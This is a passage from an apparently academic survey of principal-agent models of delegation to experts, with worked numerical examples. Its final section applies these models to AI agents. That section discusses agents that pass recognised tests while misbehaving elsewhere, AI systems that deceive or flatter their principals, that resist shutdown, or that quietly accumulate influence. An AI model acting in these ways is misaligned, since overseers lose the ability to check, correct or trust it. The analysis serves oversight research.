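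But the principal can follow the ally principle only if it knows each candidate's bias. If it doesn't, the variance of the bias adds to its expected loss, as it did for the legislature that was unsure what its toxicologists would want. An all-knowing candidate whose bias averages 0 with a standard deviation of 3 gives the principal an expected loss of 0 + 9 = 9. An equally expert candidate with a known bias of 2.5 gives it a loss of only 6.25, although the first looks like the closer ally. The ally from the earlier example, with a bias of 0.5 and large errors, gives it less than half the expected loss of the first candidate.

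The expected loss from uncertainty about the agent's aims also adds up across decisions. If an agent controls nine separate policies, and its bias on each averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the total expected loss is again 9. A principal might be sure enough of an agent's aims to delegate one policy and still be unwise to delegate all nine.

The obvious response is to test candidates before appointing them. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be loyal, with a bias of 0, or disloyal, with a bias of 3. Without a test, the principal expects to lose 4.5 per decision. If loyal candidates always pass and only one in five disloyal candidates passes, the expected loss from appointing a candidate who passes falls to 1.5.

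But a disloyal candidate that understands the test will pass it. Suppose the test is one real decision, and the job consists of 100 more. The candidate loses 9 by acting loyally in the test, but getting the job is worth 900 to it, compared with having a loyal agent do the work. So it acts loyally, everyone passes, and the principal still expects to lose 4.5. To separate loyal from disloyal candidates, the test would have to matter more to a disloyal candidate than the whole job. If the candidate realises that the test decision won't take effect, it loses nothing by passing.

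Hidden tests are more promising. Suppose the principal secretly checks 2 per cent of the decisions an agent makes in office, and the agent can't tell which. A disloyal agent that cares only about policy gains nothing by acting loyally for ever, so at some point it has to do what it wants. Once it starts, the principal will catch it after 50 decisions on average. But an agent that can recognise the checked decisions can behave well in those and do as it likes in the rest. Whether AI systems can recognise tests is a question for experiments. Like any other inspection, hidden tests help little when there is an evaluation gap.

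Another approach is to make candidates give something up. In Gailmard and Patty's model, only zealots stay in a badly paid job and put effort into learning it, so these choices identify them. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) similarly find that suitable wages and promotion standards can separate zealots from slackers. But a sacrifice shows only how much someone cares about policy, not which policy they want. A person who hopes to weaken the limit on the solvent may accept the same pay cut as one who hopes to tighten it.

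A candidate's behavior before it had any reason to please the principal is better evidence. An official who argued for strict limits for twenty years, even though doing so did her career some harm, probably believes in them. Parties can learn a good deal about their candidates this way, which is part of why Strøm thought parliamentary systems were good at vetting. An agent that has always expected to face selection has no such record.

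## Voters who cannot judge the results, 1986–2007

Voters seldom have a twenty-year record to study before they elect someone, but they can see her results in office and vote her out at the next election. In *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, Ferejohn (1986) asked how much control this gives voters when they cannot see what she did to produce those results.

In his model, the officeholder first learns how favourable conditions are and then decides how hard to work. Performance is her effort multiplied by the conditions, and voters see only the product. They set a target and re-elect anyone who meets it. She never works harder than the target requires, and if she can't meet it, she doesn't work at all.

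As an invented example, suppose conditions are equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and another term is worth 3 units of effort to the incumbent. If the target is 3, she always meets it. If it is 6, she gives up in the worst conditions but meets it in the other two, so performance averages 4. If it is 9, she meets it only in the best conditions, and the average falls back to 3. The best target is therefore 6. Voters who could see the conditions would demand 3, 6 or 9 depending on the conditions, and get an average of 6.

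Ferejohn expected officials with a larger informational advantage to gain more from it at the voters' expense. They do here, but only up to a point. With 99 possible conditions instead of three, the best target still gets voters about half of what they would get if fully informed. Voters who know nothing about the job can keep a good deal of control if they can measure performance, as they can with economic growth.

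Voters also have to agree on what to measure. Ferejohn shows that an incumbent can exploit voters who each look only at their own gains. If she needs the support of two towns out of three, she can drop any town that asks for too much, so the towns undercut one another. Voters avoid this by judging her on an overall measure, such as the state of the whole economy.

Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment also titled *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, corrected Ferejohn's solution, which kept the target constant. Voters do better with targets that become more lenient over time, because these get more effort from the politician early on.

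### Punishing bad results or choosing good people

In Ferejohn's model, all politicians have the same aims and abilities. Voters have to punish bad performance even though the challenger would be no better. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999), Fearon argued that elections make more sense as a way to select good officials than as a way to sanction poor performance.

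Even small differences between candidates can undermine voters' threat to punish an incumbent. Suppose she has been lazy, but voters still think she is slightly more honest than her challenger. They should keep her, and if she expects that, she has less reason to work.

To punish officials, voters need to see results well enough to compare them with a target, and to select good ones, they need evidence that is more likely under a good official than a bad one. In *Replacement and Reputation*, Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) combine punishment and selection in a model with good politicians, who always make an effort, and opportunists, who may shirk. They find that good long-run outcomes are always attainable. Where conditions make it hard to motivate opportunists, voters never fully discipline them, and good outcomes come mostly from selection. However, this model also assumes that voters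 observe performance.

### Why experts do what is popular

If results arrive after the vote, voters can judge only the decision itself. Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts showed in 2001 how this can lead an informed executive to pander by choosing a popular policy despite having information that it is wrong. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011), in an account of their work, traces pandering to an "asymmetric burden of proof", meaning that only an official who makes the unpopular choice needs results to vindicate her.

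In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), Maskin and Tirole asked when voters would do better with an official they can't remove. In an invented case that follows their model, a town with solvent in its wells can either filter the water or clean up the ground. Voters think there is a 70 per cent chance that filtering is the right choice. The official knows which option is right, but nobody else will find out before the election. Sixty per cent of officials share the voters' aims, and the rest prefer whichever option is wrong for the voters.

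If all officials followed their own preferences, 78 per cent of those who chose filters would share the voters' aims, compared with 39 per cent of those who chose the clean-up. Voters therefore have reason to re-elect officials who choose filters. But an official who cares most about staying in office will then choose filters regardless of what she knows. She is right 70 per cent of the time, no more often than a referendum would be, and voters learn nothing about her.

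An irremovable official does what she prefers, so she is right whenever her aims match the voters', which here is 60 per cent of the time. She would do better than the accountable official only if that probability exceeded 0.7, the voters' own chance of being right. This threshold falls towards 0.5 as voters know less.

The table uses Maskin and Tirole's formulas to give the expected number of right decisions out of two, with an election between them. All officials follow their own preferences in the second decision because they face no further election.

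| Chance the popular choice is right | Chance an official shares voters' aims | Two referendums | Removable official, office matters most | Removable official, policy matters most | Irremovable official |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.30 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.66 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.20 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.60 | 1.6 |

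A removable official can be the best choice only if she cares most about policy, because voters then learn something about her aims from her first decision and can replace her. For this reason, Maskin and Tirole would give elected officials more discretion than unelected ones. This advantage disappears in the last two rows, where voters have no idea which option is right. They can't infer an official's aims from the option she chose, so elections no longer help them select officials by their aims.

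Pandering also discourages officials from learning. Suppose an official values getting her preferred policy at 10 and another term at 6, and that she and the voters initially think filters are right with probability 0.7. Research would change her choice 30 per cent of the time. If she is irremovable, the research is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 to her. If voters can remove her, she loses the next term by acting on surprising findings, so the research is worth only 0.3 × (10 − 6) = 1.2. Gailmard and Patty reached a similar conclusion about job security for civil servants. Maskin and Tirole add that a politician would happily pay for opinion polls, though these would not improve her knowledge of water.

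Politicians sometimes take unpopular positions, and the theory allows for this. In the model by Canes-Wrone and colleagues, an executive who wants to look competent can sometimes improve his chances of re-election by choosing an unpopular policy that is in the public interest. He may also choose one that is both unpopular and bad. A later study of American presidents by Canes-Wrone and Shotts, reported by Newswise, found that those with approval ratings well above or below average were the most likely to take unpopular positions. This makes sense if a single popular decision would be unlikely to change whether they won.

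### Results that arrive before the vote

Faster feedback can reverse the comparison. Suppose another term is worth twice as much to an official as getting her way now. If voters have a better than even chance of learning the truth before the election, she chooses the right policy even when she prefers the wrong one. Maskin and Tirole call this forward-looking pandering, because she is trying to please voters who may know more by election day than they do now. In the case with filters, the town would get 1.6 right decisions on average, more than any option in the first row of the table.

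So voters don't need to understand a decision when the official makes it, as long as they can recognise a good result and see it before the next election. Maskin and Tirole suggest that independent evaluators, such as the General Accounting Office, can help voters see results sooner. They would make the evaluators unelected, since elected ones might pander too. But even a very good evaluator couldn't report on the solvent's slow-developing cancers before the election.

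### Seeing the decision but not the results

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, showed that when a legislature can't observe results, watching everything the expert does can make matters worse. In his model, experts want to look able, and they don't know how able they are.

His example, with chemicals added here for illustration, assumes that half of all chemicals are dangerous and half of all experts are good. A good expert always recognises a dangerous chemical but can only guess about a harmless one, while a bad expert guesses about both. If the principal sees only whether the expert was right, the expert follows his own evidence and is right 5/8 of the time.

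Now suppose the principal also sees what he decided. If experts were still following their evidence, the principal would draw these conclusions:

| Expert's decision | Chemical turns out to be | Chance that he is a good expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous | Dangerous | 2/3 |
| Dangerous | Harmless | 1/2 |
| Harmless | Dangerous | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmless | 1/2 |

Calling a chemical dangerous never makes an expert look worse than calling it harmless, and sometimes makes the expert look much better. So every expert calls every chemical dangerous. They are right only half the time, and the principal can no longer tell good experts from bad ones.

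The harm depends on good experts being much better at recognising harmful chemicals than harmless ones. If they also recognised harmless chemicals at least three times in four, they could follow their evidence even with the principal watching, and the extra information would help the principal identify good experts.

The principal in this example always learns the truth about the chemical eventually. Prat also considers cases such as a health reform, whose provisions are public at once but whose effects take years to appear. Only the fear of being proved wrong discourages conformity, so the less often the principal learns the results, the more harm revealing decisions can do. This is a problem for a principal with an evaluation gap, because it can often observe only decisions. Keeping decisions secret would prevent the conformity, but the principal may struggle to keep a promise not to look,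 because it will always have a reason to once the expert has decided. Secrecy would also protect an expert whose aims were wrong.

Prat cites a 1992 comparison by Josef Lakonishok and colleagues suggesting that American pension funds earned less on shares than mutual funds did. Pension funds answer to professionals who ask managers to explain their strategy, while most investors in mutual funds look only at yearly returns. The comparison fits the theory, although other differences between the two kinds of fund might explain the gap.

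In Prat's model, an agent so capable that nobody doubted its ability would have no reason to conform. Maskin and Tirole's problem would remain, because their officials already know the right answer and voters doubt the officials' aims, not their ability.

### Officials who answer to other experts

Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), concluded that unelected officials are better for technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort, or when people are very unsure whether a policymaker has the ability needed. Unlike Maskin and Tirole's judge, their bureaucrat is accountable. He wants professional peers, or the public, to think him talented, as a central banker does, while their politician only wants to do well enough to win.

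In the model, the outcome is ability plus effort plus luck, and observers see only the total. If ability varies a lot, observers take a good outcome as a sign of the bureaucrat's ability, so he works hard. The politician works less, because her effort is less likely to decide whether she passes the voters' threshold. The following figures come from the model's formulas, with the cost of effort set to half the square of effort and the rewards of talent and office both set to 1.

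| Variance of ability | Variance of luck | Bureaucrat's effort | Politician's effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Alesina and Tabellini find that poor monitoring alone favours neither politicians nor bureaucrats, because both make less effort when luck has more influence on results. In these figures, though, the bureaucrat's effort falls faster, and he eventually works less than the politician. Professional reputation is a weak motive when results are almost no evidence of talent. The usual defence of independent experts is strongest when their colleagues can judge them, and weaker when the evaluation gap is extreme.

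### Do wide gaps favour experts nobody can remove?

Maskin and Tirole conclude that non-accountability is most desirable when voters know little about the right decision, information is hard to acquire and feedback is slow. All three are likely when the agent is far more expert than the voters. In their model, if voters can judge the right decision no better than a coin toss, they are better off with an expert they cannot remove than with one who panders to them, provided the expert's aims are more likely than not to match their own.

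This argument is correct within the model, but it treats the voters' knowledge of the issue and the probability that the expert shares their aims as separate numbers. Maskin and Tirole note that this probability also measures how well voters can screen officials, and a gap in expertise may make screening harder. Suppose that as the subject becomes more technical, the chance that the popular choice is right falls from 0.7 to 0.55, while the chance that an appointed expert shares the voters' aims falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The irremovable expert then goes from being the better choice to being the worse one.

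The threshold of one half also assumes that a hostile expert can do no more harm than an unlucky guess. With an option gap, the expert might find an option that is far worse. Suppose a right decision is worth 1, an ordinary wrong one 0, and the option a hostile expert would choose −4. A coin toss between the right decision and the ordinary wrong one is worth 0.5 on average. An expert that voters cannot remove does better than the coin toss only if the chance that it shares their aims is above 0.9.

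Shorter terms reduce the risk without requiring the expert to please anyone. If 60 per cent of candidates share the voters' aims, one expert who makes two decisions gets both right 60 per cent of the time and both wrong 40 per cent. Two experts who make one decision each are right equally often on average, but both are wrong only 16 per cent of the time.

Voters could also compare many candidates. Maskin and Tirole consider an election in which candidates make binding promises and won't promise a policy they dislike just to win. If most candidates share the voters' aims, the policy that most of them promise is probably right. With 101 independent candidates, each with a 60 per cent chance of sharing those aims, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. If the chance were 40 per cent, the majority would be wrong just as often, and voters with no view of their own couldn't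 tell from the count which case they were in.

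## Expertise the principal cannot acquire or take back, 1997–2021

Voters who dismiss an expert still need someone who understands the job. The right to dismiss or overrule is of little help if nobody on the principal's side knows when to use it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A principal who stays uninformed keeps only formal authority.

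"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (1997) models a principal and an agent who choose among projects that look identical until somebody investigates. At least one would be a disaster, so neither side wants to pick blindly. Each decides how hard to investigate, then learns either everything about the projects or nothing. If the principal holds formal authority and learns the facts, she picks her favourite. If only the agent learns them, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, because it is probably acceptable and a blind choice might not be.

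The main result is that the agent investigates more and the principal investigates less when she gives him formal authority. He no longer risks being overruled after doing the work, and her knowledge now affects the decision only when he has none. The table applies Aghion and Tirole's formulas to invented costs. Each side gets 1 from its own favourite project and nothing from the other side's, unless both favour the same project.

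| Chance that both prefer the same project | Who has formal authority | Chance that the principal learns the facts | Chance that the agent does | Principal's payoff after costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | Principal | 40% | 48% | 0.35 |
| 40% | Agent | 12% | 76% | 0.32 |
| 60% | Principal | 34% | 53% | 0.43 |
| 60% | Agent | 13% | 74% | 0.46 |

The principal should keep formal authority over the less congenial agent and give it to the more congenial one, as the ally principle suggests. But if the subject becomes so difficult that she can't learn anything, it no longer matters who holds formal authority. With these costs, the agent learns the facts 80 per cent of the time either way, and his favourite project goes ahead whenever he does, so keeping authority doesn't protect her or discourage him from learning.

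This assumes that the agent's preferred proposal never harms the principal. If it might, she can reject any proposal until he shows that it isn't the harmful one, which works if she can check the evidence.

A subordinate may also prefer to keep his principal ignorant. Suppose he has files that would make her investigation easier. He hides them if there is a 40 per cent chance that they want the same project, because an informed principal would probably overrule him. If the chance is 60 per cent, he hands them over, because she may find a project he likes when he has found nothing. Weber's officials, who guarded their secrets carefully, behaved like the subordinate who hides his files. An agent with formal authority has no such reason to hide information.

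### One secret or many

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal cannot infer one project's value from another's, whereas in the single-shock model one recommendation can reveal everything the expert knows. Callander (2008), in *A Theory of Policy Expertise*, argued that most political science had used the single-shock model's very simple idea of expertise, and proposed one in which a recommendation reveals only part of what the expert knows.

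In an invented example, a town council wants to reduce the algae in a lake to 0 on some scale, but the fisheries agency wants 2 because fish feed on algae. The agency recommends five doses of a treatment, and the council knows that the agency always recommends the number of doses that will leave the algae at 2.

If every dose removes exactly 1 unit of algae, the agency's only secret is how much the lake had to start with. The council can work out that it had 7 units, so it orders seven doses and hits its target. An agency that expected this would not have given honest advice.

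Now suppose everyone can measure the 7, but each dose favours some species over others, so its effect is irregular. An extra dose removes 1 unit on average, with a variance of 5. The agency knows what every dose would do and recommends the smallest that leaves exactly 2. The council learns that five doses will leave 2 and that any smaller dose would leave more. Beyond five, it knows only the average effect, and its uncertainty grows with every dose. (Economists call such an irregular path Brownian motion.)

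| Doses | Loss if the starting level was the only secret | Expected loss if each dose has an irregular effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5, as recommended | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 7 | 0 | 10 |
| 8 | 1 | 16 |

In the last column the council does best to accept the advice, although it knows the direction of the agency's bias, so the agency has no reason to lie. If the variance were only 1 per dose, a sixth dose would cut the expected loss from 4 to 2, and the council would overrule the agency. This is why Callander predicts that legislatures can delegate only issues that are complex enough. Complexity solves the commitment problem that arose when a legislature could subtract the agency's bias from its published decision.

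The council benefits considerably from this. Without advice, its best guess would be four and a half doses, with an expected loss of nearly 29. But it does no better by keeping the right to decide than it would by letting the agency decide. Aybas and Callander (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, prove that an expert whose advice nobody can check can get exactly the outcome she would choose with full authority. In Callander's earlier version, this required the expert's bias to be small. They find that it can also happen when the bias is large, if the expert's rule for choosing a recommendation makes the alternatives look worse.

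All of this assumes that the council weighs risks correctly. *Learning from others* (2014) tested this kind of uncertainty in the laboratory and found that people adjusted to it but departed from the best strategy in important ways, particularly in more complex situations.

### What an adviser chooses to show

The council might ask for evidence as well as a recommendation. In *The Power of Referential Advice*, Callander, Lambert and Matouschek (2021) study an adviser who can hide facts but can't invent them. They find that she gains by revealing some alternatives along with the option she recommends.

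Suppose a transport agency has a long list of possible bus services, numbered by how much work they create for it. The agency wants the lowest number it can get, and the town wants an outcome of 10. Each step up the list raises the outcome by 1 on average, with a variance of 4. The agency knows that options 0 to 6 would produce outcomes of 0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 6.

If the agency reveals only option 5, the town faces a loss of 9 (the square of 10 − 7). The town would rather gamble on option 6, which it expects to produce 8, with an expected loss of 4 + 4 = 8. So the agency reveals everything up to option 6, where the outcome falls back to 6. The best remaining gamble is then option 8, with an expected loss of 12, so the town settles for option 5. Everything the agency revealed was true, but it stopped once the town no longer wanted to try an unrevealed option, even though option 7 or 8 might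 have been perfect for the town.

Callander and colleagues conclude that such rich advice can leave the decision-maker worse off in most cases than if he had received no advice. He still wants it because it prevents rare disasters. They also find that he would benefit from rules forcing advisers to keep their advice simple, though most people would demand the opposite from an expert they distrust. Complete disclosure would benefit him even more, but in their model advisers continue it only if he treats any omission with extreme suspicion.

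The town at least knows that the seven outcomes are genuine. If there were an evaluation gap, it wouldn't know that, and the agency could make up a bad result for option 6.

### Competence and control

Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl moved the argument from information to power in *Competence versus Control* (2020). Most governors, their term for principals of every kind, work through intermediaries that supply something the governor lacks, such as expertise, credibility, legitimacy or the capacity to operate on the ground. A competent intermediary gains leverage because it can withhold what the governor needs. Tight control reduces that leverage but also tends to damage the competence, so a governor has trouble getting an intermediary that is both very capable and very obedient.

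Even a perfectly informed governor would face the same dilemma, because knowing that an intermediary is misbehaving doesn't help if nobody else can do its job. *The competence–control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies* (Rittberger 2024) applies the idea to the European Union, whose member governments regulate their common market through the Commission and many other intermediaries.

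The four also edited a book, *The Governor's Dilemma*, whose subjects include colonial empires and support for foreign rebels. The East India Company, which the English Crown chartered in 1600, is a familiar example of colonial rule through an intermediary. The Company had ships, money and local contacts that no government department could match. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and by 1803, according to William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019), its army was twice the size of Britain's.

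Parliament took control back slowly. It attached conditions when it rescued the Company from near-bankruptcy in 1773, and in 1784 it created a Board of Control to supervise the Company's government of India. The Crown replaced the Company only in 1858, after a huge rebellion. Even then it kept most of the Company's officials, and the law required at least nine of the fifteen members of the new advisory council in London to have spent ten years in India. The Crown could abolish the Company but couldn't do without the people who knew how to run it. (Expertise wasn't the Company's only source of leverage. Letters took months to arrive, and many members of Parliament owned its shares.)

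American support for the Afghan rebels who fought the Soviet army in the 1980s went through two layers of intermediaries. The CIA had the money and weapons, but Pakistan's intelligence service had the border camps, languages and contacts. Pakistan insisted on choosing which rebels got the weapons, and it favoured Islamist parties, especially the one led by Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, who was openly hostile to the United States. Supplying the rebels directly would have given the CIA more control, but it would have lost Pakistan's help and some of the secrecy.

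The arrangement achieved its main aim when Soviet troops left in 1989. But the weapons included more than 2,000 portable anti-aircraft missiles. Steve Coll reports in *Ghost Wars* (2004) that about 600 were still missing in 1996, and that the CIA was paying $80,000 to $150,000 for each one it bought back. The CIA knew the missiles were dangerous in the wrong hands, but it had no way to deliver them without giving up control over where they went.

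### Losing the skill to take the job back

Britain never had its own administration in India to use instead of the Company's. Other principals start with the skill they need and lose it by delegating. In the table of investigations above, the principal's chance of learning the facts falls by more than half once the agent has formal authority. If skill comes from practice, a principal who investigates less this year finds it harder to investigate next year, which gives her another reason to leave the work to the agent.

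Aghion and Tirole sensibly advise principals to keep the decisions they know well from experience. Principals gain that experience by making the decisions, and it fades after they delegate them. Ten years after delegating a decision, a principal may know so little about it that, by the same advice, she should leave it with the agent.

An agent can also drift further once its principal has lost the skill to do the work itself. Suppose a ministry that maps flood risks with its own staff has an expected loss of 4 a year, in the units of the spatial model. It gives the work to a firm that makes no errors but has a bias of b, which gives the ministry a loss of b². At first the ministry would take the work back if b exceeded 2. After ten years its mappers have retired, and hiring and training new ones would cost the equivalent of 12 a year over the period it plans for. The ministry will now accept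 any loss below 4 + 12 = 16, so the firm can let its bias grow to 4, and the ministry may be right to keep the contract even if it sees this happening.

A government that relies on a firm for mapping may not gain much by switching to another. Gailmard and Patty treat a bureaucrat's expertise as specific to the relationship with the government. If the same is true of the firm's expertise, its successor will have to learn the job from the start. The government could keep its bargaining power by doing a tenth of the mapping itself, but that work is an easy target for budget cuts because it looks wasteful while the firm behaves well.

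The US Coast Guard showed that a principal can take work back, though with difficulty. In 2002 it hired a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to manage the replacement of its ships and aircraft. The venture lengthened eight patrol boats, their hulls buckled, and the Coast Guard withdrew all eight in 2006. It helped that people without expertise could see the failure. In 2007 the Coast Guard decided to manage the programme itself, and it then struggled for years to find enough qualified staff. It had been short of such people before it signed the contract, so the case is better evidence that taking work back is hard than that delegation destroys skill.

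### A secretariat that is too good

Some principals may not want a very competent agent. *A Political Economy of International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, 2021, early draft) models a body like the World Bank in which a powerful state pays a large share of the costs. That state cares only about a project's political value, while the other members care only about its value for development. The secretariat wants as many projects as possible but strongly dislikes having one voted down.

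The United States had about 16 per cent of the World Bank's votes in 2021. Under simple majority rule, a project needs about 40 per cent of the remaining votes if the United States supports it and about 60 per cent if the United States opposes it. If each member has only a rough idea of what a project is worth, a mediocre one might get half of the remaining votes, which is enough to pass only with American support. The secretariat can work this out, so it recommends mediocre projects that the United States likes and holds back equally mediocre ones that the United States dislikes.

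A perfectly informed secretariat reports each project's true value when it makes a recommendation, so all the other members see the same figure and vote the same way. Whether a project needs 40 or 60 per cent of their votes then makes no difference. The powerful state loses its influence while still paying its share, so it may leave. The other members would leave if the secretariat knew too little. Malis and colleagues conclude that everyone stays only if the secretariat is competent but not "too good" at its job.

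The powerful state is threatened because the other principals learn the truth, not because the secretariat drifts. The secretariat has no favourite projects and reports honestly. The prediction still needs testing, and the draft's assumption that the powerful state cares nothing for development is deliberately harsh. But it suggests that when an agent has several principals, better expertise can benefit most of them and still make the agent lose its largest backer.

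### Expertise of the principal's own

Principals have sometimes responded to an expert agent by hiring their own experts. Until the 1970s Congress depended heavily on the president's budget office for economic forecasts and estimates. It created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974, after a bitter dispute with Richard Nixon, who had refused to spend money Congress had voted for. Twenty years later the Clinton administration said its health plan would reduce the federal deficit by $59 billion over six years. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that the plan would increase it by $74 billion. This was unwelcome to the Democrats who controlled both chambers, because it contradicted a president of their own party.

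The office has only a few hundred staff, far fewer than the departments whose plans it examines. That number is enough because the office checks proposals instead of designing them. In the lake example, the council could hire a laboratory to test whether five doses leave the algae at 2. One test would be enough, however irregular the treatment's effects. The test would satisfy Lupia and McCubbins's knowledge condition and protect the council from an agency that lies about its own proposal.

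Finding something better than the proposal takes far more work. In a conference paper on elections, Callander (2008) has citizens learn about an irregular path by trying one policy at a time. Each result gives them some information about other policies, and how much they learn depends on how far apart the trials are. Suppose the council has tested two doses d units apart, and each unit adds a variance of 5. Halfway between them, the remaining variance is 5d/4, which is 5 when the tests are four units apart and 1.25 when they are one unit apart. Quadrupling the number of tests therefore only halves the typical error. If each unit added a hundred times as much variance, the council would need a hundred times as many tests for the same accuracy. In the single-shock model, one test would always be enough.

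An office of a few hundred people can thus keep a much larger agency honest about its proposals, but it can't review every option the agency could have proposed. If the agency's advantage grew because it had explored vastly more options, Congress would have to expand the office almost as fast to find the ones the agency left out. Congress has sometimes cut its expert staff instead. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and closed it in 1995 to save money.

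A legislature's own expert office is another agent, and legislators who can't judge the work of a department's economists have the same problem with the office's economists. But they can check the office's record. The Congressional Budget Office regularly compares its old forecasts with what happened, and a legislator can see how far off they were without knowing any economics.

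## AI systems as the agent: which assumptions still hold

Most models of delegation assume that the agent has motives like those of economists at the Congressional Budget Office, who want salaries, careers and the respect of other economists. An AI system may have none of these motives, and researchers have argued for some years about whether the theory still applies to an agent without them.

An early version of the argument, which took place online in 2019 and 2020, was about rents. A rent is what an agent gets above the minimum it would have accepted to do the job. Suppose effort costs a worker 10 and raises a project's chance of success from 50 to 90 per cent. Her employer can't see her effort, so he pays her only if the project succeeds, and he can't fine her if it fails. Effort raises her chance of being paid by 40 percentage points, so the payment must be at least 25 to make it worthwhile.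 With that payment she earns 22.5 on average, which gives her a rent of 12.5 over the 10 he would need to pay if he could see her effort.

The rent has a limit because the employer can decline to pay it. If success is worth 100 to him, he keeps 67.5 on average with the payment and 50 without it. If success is worth only 50, he keeps 22.5 with the payment and 25 without it, so he doesn't offer the payment.

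The economist Robin Hanson used this literature to challenge Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had described a future in which AI systems pursue slightly wrong goals and gradually gain influence at humans' expense. Hanson took this to mean that cleverer agents would extract such large rents that their principals ended up worse off. He thought anyone who predicted that should explain why AI would differ so radically from the agents economists had already studied.

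Critics had two good replies. The first was that rents stay limited only while the principal understands what it is agreeing to. In the standard models, the principal knows every action the agent might take, and the agent is rarely the better reasoner. A principal unaware of a possible catastrophic action may accept a bargain it should have refused. The second reply was that Christiano's scenario doesn't need large rents. An agent could save modest ones and spend them on influence later, and contract theory doesn't cover what agents do with their earnings.

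Hanson was right to ask for an explanation, but models that assume there are no unforeseen actions can't show that such actions are harmless. Adding these actions to a model doesn't help much, because the result follows almost directly from whichever action the modeller adds. Examining each assumption separately is more useful.

### Motives, pay and dismissal

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, think the vocabulary of delegation transfers well to AI but the assumption of self-interest doesn't. They assume an agent that may have inherited or developed dispositions that diverge from what its principal specified, rather than one with interests of its own.

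In the spatial model, the principal loses b² whether the agent's bias comes from a toxicologist caring too much about health or a training process rewarding the wrong thing. The results about caps and like-minded agents therefore still hold, provided the AI system picks the permitted option closest to its own target. Results that depend on what the agent wants for itself are less likely to hold. Niskanen's bureau offers 40 kilometres of water main because its head wants a large budget, and Gailmard and Patty's zealots study because they hope to use what they learn.

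Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds limited but growing evidence that current AI agents pursue something like self-interest. Often the problem is competence rather than disloyalty, as when a customer service system misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar case. In the spatial model, such a system has a large s, the size of its errors, which better incentives wouldn't reduce.

The assumption that agents respond to pay and punishment fails most clearly. In Lupia and McCubbins's example, a $10 penalty stopped an informant from telling a lie that would have gained him $8. A system that doesn't value money won't respond to the penalty. Designers could try to make it value money, but Kolt warns that this might backfire. An agent that cares about its own resources has a conflict of interest whenever it handles someone else's, which is the problem that agency law tries to solve.

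Principals can still remove a bad AI system by switching it off, even if the threat of being switched off never affected its behavior. So Fearon's account of elections, in which voters select good officials, applies better to AI systems than Ferejohn's, in which the threat of losing office makes officials work. Kolt adds that switching a system off may be very disruptive once important services depend on it, and impossible if it can resist.

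Principals can still penalize the company that trained the system. If a ministry can recover $10 million from the company whenever the system misleads it, the company has a reason to train the system not to. This deters the system only indirectly, through its training, and somebody still has to detect the lie.

Incentives also matter during training, when developers reward some outputs over others. A system trained on people's approval may learn to produce what they approve of, much as officials who fear complaints learn to avoid them. The theory of bad incentives may therefore be more useful to developers than to the ministry that later uses the system.

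### A bias that moves and actions nobody listed

Many of the classic models treat the bias b as a fixed number that the principal knows. This assumption was already doubtful for officials and is worse for AI. A system may behave as intended on tasks like those in its training but differently on new ones, and the developer may replace it with a new version. The principal then faces an extra loss equal to the variance of the bias, as Bawn's work suggested, and past experience with the system becomes a weaker guide to its future behavior.

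The assumption that the principal knows every available action fails too. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a machine told to reverse ocean acidification. It finds a catalyst that works very quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, which nobody had forbidden because nobody had thought of it.

Kolt discusses a user who instructs an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without specifying which site to use, what the agent may sell or how it may find customers. Under American agency law, a human agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants, and sometimes must ask.

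Baum and colleagues point out that human agents manage this partly through years of professional experience, and that a manager can correct a misunderstanding in conversation. They think an AI agent's principal has to write down much more. In their example, the head of a research group has a system handle dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. Approving every message would save her no time, so she decides in advance on rules, values and the conditions under which the system should consult her. She later inspects the records and revises the rules.

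This is a sensible way to run an office, though it may understate what the system already knows. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing could have a good idea of which emails would embarrass a professor, but it is less certain whether the model would act on that knowledge. The conditions for consulting her also work only if the system recognises when one applies, so she relies on the agent itself to pull the fire alarm.

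### A principal who can be persuaded

All the models also depend on the principal's preferences staying fixed. Suppose the principal wants an outcome of 0, but the agent wants and delivers 3. The principal's loss is 9. If the agent then persuades the principal that 3 was the right target, the loss measured by the new preferences is zero. The principal will say it is satisfied, renew the contract and perhaps widen the agent's discretion.

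Officials have always tried to persuade ministers, and often they should. If toxicologists produce good evidence that the solvent is worse than anyone thought, a legislature that lowers its preferred limit from 10 to 6 has learned something, and the change isn't drift. But a principal with an evaluation gap can't easily tell whether it has been informed or manipulated. Kolt notes that AI systems can already deceive and manipulate people, including through flattery. The assumption doesn't fail every time a system gives advice, but a principal can no longer treat its own satisfaction as evidence that the assumption holds.

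### What is easier than with officials

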